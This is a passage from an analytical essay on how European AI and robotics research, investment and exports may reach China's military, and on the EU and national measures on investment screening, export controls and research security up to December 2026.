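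But research with a Chinese military partner does not always involve military AI. The Financial Times found joint papers between Imperial College London and Chinese military-linked institutions. Trevor Taylor, a defence specialist, observed in RUSI's *Imperial College London academics worked with Chinese military-linked institutions* (2024) that the papers did not deal with AI or the other technologies that Western governments consider most important. A Guardian report about Jari, a Chinese weapons maker, is more concerning. Jari sought access to AI through a partnership with a British university, an arrangement that Charles Parton, a China specialist, called "clearly highly inappropriate" in RUSI's *Chinese firm sought to use UK university links to access AI*. The Guardian report does not prove that Jari got that access.

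Chinese purchases of and investments in European companies matter less in AI than the Kuka case might suggest. Chinese investors took part in only 98 of European AI companies' 8,037 funding deals from 2017 to 2022. MERICS says this is probably an undercount, because some Chinese-controlled funds have their headquarters elsewhere. One of the larger deals involved Agile Robots, a German-Chinese company in Munich that makes industrial robots with AI software. It later bought Franka Emika, a Munich robotics start-up that became insolvent in 2023. A rival bidder warned that this amounted to selling the technology to China and asked the German government to intervene, but the sale went through.

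### What a shared paper proves

The MERICS annex includes "Deep Learning-Based Real-Time VPN Encrypted Traffic Identification Methods", a 2020 paper by researchers from the PLA Information Engineering University, the Luoyang Institute of Science and Technology and Tampere University of Applied Sciences in Finland. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through another computer, so that an observer cannot read it or see which sites the user visits. Many people in China use VPNs to get around censorship.

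Encryption hides the content of a message but not patterns such as the size and timing of its data packets. Researchers can train a neural network on examples of VPN traffic and ordinary traffic to tell them apart. A company could use such a tool to protect its own network, a censor to find and block VPNs, and an intelligence service to pick out connections worth investigating. The PLA university belonged to the branch of the military that handled cyber and electronic warfare, which helps explain its interest in the subject.

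Arcesati and colleagues chose their cyber security examples by combining keywords with a list of Chinese institutions that train cyber specialists or have documented links to hacking groups. The entry therefore shows that someone affiliated with a Finnish university and someone affiliated with a PLA university are listed as authors on the same work on a sensitive subject. The Finnish side may have taught the PLA something, learned from it, or added very little, because the entry doesn't show who contributed the important ideas. It also doesn't show that the PLA ever used the method.

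A "Finnish" author may not be a Finn, because MERICS believes that many authors with European affiliations are Chinese nationals studying or doing research in Europe. Most joint papers also come from contacts between individual scientists rather than formal partnerships, so a university's management may not know about them. The PLA can read any paper once it is published, but a co-author also gains experience that counting papers can't measure, including the failed attempts and practical tricks that seldom appear in print.

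Tracing the technology back from China's military is just as hard. In research completed in 2024 for the Dutch defence ministry, Romansky, Teer and Plantenga found that outsiders understood little about the core components behind China's military AI. Without that knowledge, outsiders cannot say how much of the technology came from Europe.

### Is Europe still a "technology piggybank"?

Nouwens and Legarda wrote that China had come to see Europe as "something akin to a 'technology piggybank'", because European companies were still ahead in engineering and high-tech components, especially in robotics and cyber security. Some earlier AI research also fits this description. In 1997 the French computer science institute INRIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation founded a joint laboratory, LIAMA, to help China develop its AI research. At its peak it connected 18 laboratories.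 The Institute of Automation became one of the world's leading centres for AI and worked extensively with China's police on surveillance technology. LIAMA's last reported activities were in 2019.

By then the exchange had become much more equal. From 2017 to 2021, joint papers with China grew from about 5% to 10% of Europe's AI research, but only from 6% to 8% of China's English-language output. Of the papers that disclosed their funding, 80% had Chinese funders. MERICS concludes that knowledge now flows both ways and that Europe has an interest in working with China in fields where China leads, such as computer vision. Siemens opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2019 to recruit Chinese talent. More recently, the German company Freudenberg decided to concentrate its humanoid robot research in China, according to Yicai Global's *European Firms Must Take Advantage of China's Robotics Boom,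 CEOs Say*.

China has also begun to guard its own technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect published joint research. A few weeks later Chinese regulators stopped the Japanese group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, for $5.4 billion. Wessling (2026) reported in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* that they feared robot data would leave China and help train AI elsewhere. Germans had a similar worry in 2016 about losing a robot maker's knowledge to a foreign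 buyer.

Buying a company like Kuka would be harder today. The Centre for European Reform (2026) judges that the risk of China acquiring European technology companies has receded because governments increasingly block takeovers, although smaller deals spiked in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Chinese Investment in Europe Rises to Seven-Year High* finds that foreign scrutiny and China's own capital controls are holding back acquisitions, while Chinese companies spend more on building new sites.

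The piggybank image now fits specialised parts better than whole industries. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung (2025) described China as the leader in industrial robots, humanoid robots and drones, but still dependent on foreign suppliers for high-performance AI chips, torque sensors, carbon fibre and the compact gears that move a robot's joints. Some of these parts are small and have many civilian buyers, so checking their final use is much harder than checking who owns a company like Kuka.

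## What does she want Europe to do, and how much of it has happened?

Nouwens and Legarda want European governments to guard sensitive technology more closely and invest more in their own, while still working with China where the military risk is low. By December 2026 the EU had gone furthest on takeovers, with a new law that will require every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive sectors from January 2028. EU export controls are also binding, but some governments apply them more strictly than others. Joint research is probably the most important route for transferring AI, but the EU has mostly issued advice on it, which few governments have turned into rules.

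### The proposals of 2018

When the report appeared, only 12 member states screened foreign investments, and the EU was finalising a system for exchanging information about them. Nouwens and Legarda called this a good start but objected that governments could ignore the findings of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They wanted a stronger EU-wide mechanism or, if that proved impossible, a group of willing countries that would coordinate their own rules and attract others by tying membership to EU research money. Germany had already tightened its own rules after the Kuka takeover, and in August 2018 it stopped the Chinese company Yantai Taihai from buying Leifeld Metal Spinning, whose machines shape metal for the aerospace industry.

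They complained that the EU's list of dual-use goods was out of date, and that governments told Brussels which export licences they had refused but not which they had granted. They proposed stricter rules, a common definition of "dual-use" with countries such as the United States and Australia, and public action to block exports of technology that China wanted for its armed forces. On cyber defence, they asked for better training and more knowledge of which Chinese organisations attack European universities, companies and governments.

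Their proposal for research collaboration is more permissive. They want European universities to keep working with Chinese partners on emerging technology and to keep admitting foreign students. The EU should name the sectors that are too sensitive and restrict access to them. In all other sectors, agreements should state clearly how the partners will share data and who will own the patents.

The remaining proposals aim to promote European technology. The EU would first assess what its economies and armed forces will need, then fund dual-use research and technical education to meet those needs. Existing EU funds were slow, and none specialised in dual-use technology. Nouwens and Legarda suggested tax breaks, large government-led projects like the Apollo programme, apprenticeships, and an exchange scheme for research centres modelled on Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme.

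They reject copying China because a strategy that depends on central direction would not suit the EU, where power is divided between Brussels and the national capitals. They also reject ending cooperation, and suggest that Europe and China could work together on climate change, space exploration and ageing. Space is an odd choice, since the same report uses Galileo to show how civilian space cooperation can help the PLA. Climate research also relies on satellites that armed forces can use. Separating the sensitive sectors from the rest is therefore harder than the proposal suggests.

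### What the EU has done

| What the report proposed | Closest EU measure by December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger investment screening | Regulation of 2019 and its stricter successor of June 2026 | Binding; the new rules apply from 17 January 2028 |
| Tighter export controls | Dual-use regulation of 20 May 2021 | Binding; national authorities decide on licences |
| Better cyber defence | NIS2 directive, with common standards for 18 sectors | Binding through national laws |
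| Research cooperation under clear rules | Council recommendation of 23 May 2024 | Not binding |
| Assessment of technology needs | List of ten critical technology areas, October 2023 | Not binding |
| Dedicated dual-use funding | Commission white paper of January 2024, which discussed it as an option | None |

The resemblance does not show that the report influenced any of these measures. It can hardly have influenced the 2019 regulation, because Germany, France and Italy had started that process earlier and the EU was close to finishing it. The report's ideas on education are too general to match to any particular measure.

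The EU's 2019 investment screening regulation let governments and the Commission exchange information and warn each other about particular deals. It did not oblige any country to screen investments, so a buyer could enter the EU market through a country that had no screening. That gap closed before the new law arrived. Cyprus began screening in April 2026, the last of the 27 member states to do so, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

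The new law will therefore mainly change what governments must screen. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires a foreign buyer to get approval before completing a deal if the target company makes listed dual-use goods, works on listed semiconductor or quantum technologies, or researches listed AI technologies. It also covers purchases through a European subsidiary that a foreign investor controls. If a foreign government controls the buyer of such a company, for example through significant funding, the host country must notify the other member states and the Commission. That provision could matter for Chinese companies that depend on state money.

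Other governments can then comment, and the Commission can issue an opinion and suggest conditions. The host country must give these views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it still makes the decision. The objection from 2018 therefore still applies in part, because although a government must now screen a sensitive takeover, Brussels cannot stop it from approving the deal.

The European Parliament approved the law on 19 May 2026 and the Council, where national ministers vote, followed on 8 June, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). The law entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), and governments have 18 months from then to comply.

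The law does not require approval for small financial stakes that give the investor no influence over the company. Governments may also choose whether to screen new factories and offices, which Rhodium Group found Chinese companies were spending more on. A new site is less of a concern than a takeover, though the investor can still hire local engineers.

The new law might not cover a sale like that of Franka Emika to Agile Robots. Both companies were based in Munich, so a similar deal would need approval only if a foreign investor controlled the buyer and the target's work fell into one of the sensitive categories.

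**Export controls.** The 2021 regulation partly addresses the complaint about missing information by requiring governments to report more about their licensing. According to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, it also extends controls on surveillance technology that a foreign state could use for repression. In 2018 the Dutch government had stopped companies from exporting components that could have ended up in Chinese surveillance cameras, an early national example that Nouwens and Legarda cited. The Commission is now evaluating the regulation and collected public comments between 23 July and 15 October 2026.

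The main text on research is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024). It recommends that governments set up advice services for universities, put them in contact with intelligence agencies and have the responsible ministries work together. A draft from that May contained 14 recommendations to member states and 11 to the Commission (Council of the European Union, 2024), and one national delegation still had concerns about it. *Adoption of Council recommendation on research security*, published by ACA, an association for academic cooperation, describes the final text as "void of binding provisions".

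The EU has been stricter about its own research funding. Altynay Junusova and Antonia Hmaidi, Legarda's colleagues at MERICS, report in *Europe's research dilemma* (2026) that in February 2026 the Commission excluded Chinese research organisations from direct funding under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The exclusion is broader than anything in the 2018 report, which recommended restricting sensitive sectors rather than a whole country's institutions. But Chinese teams can still join some projects if the Chinese state pays for them.

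**Technology needs and funding.** In October 2023 the Commission listed ten technology areas as critical to economic security and started with risk assessments of four: AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. These assessments are about what Europe could lose, whereas Nouwens and Legarda had asked what its industries and armed forces would need.

Progress on funding has been even slower. In January 2024, more than five years after the report, the Commission was still treating a dedicated fund for dual-use research as one of several options. Even a generous EU fund would be small compared with national spending. Horizon Europe has about €94 billion for the seven years to 2027, while EU governments budgeted €128 billion for research and development in 2024.

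### How national governments compare

Because so much depends on national governments, Stec and Legarda compared them in MERICS's *The Europe-China Resilience Audit*, published in October 2024. It covers Britain and ten EU countries: Czechia, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Its 98 indicators, grouped under economy, security, politics and society, measure how exposed each country is to Chinese pressure and what it has done about it. Technology transfer is only a small part of the audit, which also covers trade, foreign correspondents and extradition treaties.

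The audit defines resilience as the ability to manage risks without compromising long-term development, and describes four ways to treat a risk:

- **Avoid** it by ending the exposure. A university could decline a joint project with a PLA laboratory.
- **Mitigate** it by making harm less likely or less serious, for instance by keeping sensitive data out of the project.
- **Transfer** it to a third party, as a company does when it insures an investment.
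- **Accept** it knowingly, perhaps because other risks are more urgent.

This follows the 2018 report's thinking, since three of the four options allow cooperation to continue. Transferring the risk is the least useful option for military technology, because an insurer can compensate a company for a lost factory, but nobody can take back knowledge that has reached the PLA.

All 11 countries had investment screening by 2024, but five did not cover every infrastructure sector that the EU recommends. Export controls varied in strictness, and governments used different methods to report their dual-use exports, which makes them hard to compare. Only the Netherlands and Britain had institutions to advise researchers on security. Sweden and the Netherlands did best overall.

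Hungary had strong legislation on paper but kept seeking closer ties with China, which shows why counting laws is not enough. Stec and Legarda warn against a "toolbox mentality", in which governments keep creating new powers without the political will to use them. They recommend guidelines to prevent transfers of sensitive knowledge and regular checks on whether countries carry out EU policies. They also want officials to estimate the harm from doing nothing, as well as from Chinese retaliation, when they choose a policy.

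A year later, MERICS's *Member states' resilience efforts fall short of looming challenges* (2025) found that measures to build resilience had stagnated or weakened in 26 of 44 areas. The stake at which a foreign investor must notify the government still ranged from 10% to more than 20% across countries. France had lowered its threshold for listed companies from 25% to 10%. The new EU regulation lets each country set its own threshold, so these differences can continue after January 2028.

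Research security remained uneven too. The Netherlands and Britain were still the only countries with established institutions, and Italy was building a support system. Four others had published guidelines, and the remaining four had no concrete measures. Governments were slow to respond to Chinese AI products, and only Czechia and the Netherlands had official rules on whether civil servants could use DeepSeek.

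The update recommends more EU directives, which member states must write into national law. Where those are impossible, it suggests "coalitions of the willing" and making some EU funding conditional on security measures. Nouwens and Legarda proposed a similar fallback for investment screening in 2018.

The audit's scores are a poor guide to how much technology reaches the PLA. They are relative, so the best score means only that a country did better than the other ten. MERICS publishes totals for each category but keeps the scores for individual indicators private, because a full list of weaknesses could help someone exploit them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the totals. The data come from public sources and interviews and miss measures that governments keep secret.

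Scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to security policy. Spain moved to a lower vulnerability level in 2025 mainly because it earned less from Chinese tourists. Germany's vulnerability fell partly because it held fewer meetings with Chinese officials during a change of government. The descriptions of national rules are more useful than the scores for understanding military-civil fusion.

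### Should universities check the partner or the project?

For governments that do want to act on research, the simplest check is whether the Chinese institution has military ties. This quickly and easily identifies the PLA's own universities, but Junusova and Hmaidi argue that it does not work well for other institutions. Most Chinese research organisations now have some connection to the military or state security, and a growing number conceal it. A university that rejects every partner with such a connection would end most of its cooperation with China, while one that tolerates these connections needs another way to distinguish harmless work from dangerous work.

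They therefore want universities to examine each project, including its technology and the institutions involved. They compare this to investment screening, where officials judge each purchase separately. But a takeover happens once, whereas researchers often change direction during a project, so a single check at the start may not be enough.

Junusova and Hmaidi's main example is earth observation. Climate scientists use satellite images to find sources of emissions and monitor permafrost. The same images can show ship and vehicle movements, and both sides in the Ukraine war have used such satellites to help direct strikes. In 2025 the EU launched BioClima, a climate and biodiversity project with Chinese participants. Looking up the participants would show who employs them. A project-level check would also cover whether the work improves sensors and image analysis or only applies existing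 data to forests and farmland. Junusova and Hmaidi do not say whether BioClima would pass, and reasonable people could disagree about a project that helps both climate research and surveillance.

EU advice already combines the two methods. The Council of the European Union asks research organisations to consider four things together: their own weaknesses, such as financial dependence on the partner; the field of research; the partner's country; and the partner itself, including what it intends to do with the results. The 2018 report starts with the field, since it calls for the EU to name sensitive sectors. These approaches are compatible, because a list of sensitive fields could determine which projects need a closer look. The harder disagreements are about who pays for the checks, who makes the final decision and how the checks affect Chinese researchers.

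Cost is the most practical objection. Junusova and Hmaidi admit that project checks will be expensive and unwelcome when university budgets are already strained. With thousands of joint AI papers a year, universities would have a lot to check, even if many papers came from the same projects. They could limit the work by reserving detailed checks for sensitive fields. They could also share specialists through a national service like the Dutch Contact Point for Knowledge Security, instead of each needing its own experts on missile guidance or Chinese military institutes.

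Academic freedom is a more basic objection. Under the Council's text, researchers may choose their partners, and universities are primarily responsible for international cooperation. A government veto over projects would weaken both principles. Nouwens and Legarda reported in 2018 that Australian academics defended their Chinese partnerships on similar grounds when security agencies criticised them. The usual reply is that academic freedom brings responsibility, and that export law already limits what researchers may share. Universities also have a conflict of interest, because they gain money and publications from a partnership while the public bears most of the security risk. That is a good argument for outside advice on sensitive projects, but not for ministry control over ordinary research.

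Checks can also cast suspicion on Chinese researchers who have done nothing wrong. The Council tells governments to avoid discrimination and to apply the same policies to every country. Yet its examples of risky countries include those with an "aggressive civil-military fusion strategy", which fits China better than almost any other country, so officially neutral rules will affect Chinese applicants more than most. Project-level checks could reduce the unfairness because they focus on the work rather than a person's nationality.

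Checks on research topics would not catch everything. The NUDT graduate with the German doctorate might have passed a check of his thesis topic, because the warning sign was his employer. Universities can ask about military employers without treating every Chinese student as a suspect, so there is a good case for checking the institution when the PLA runs it and the project when the link to the PLA is less direct.
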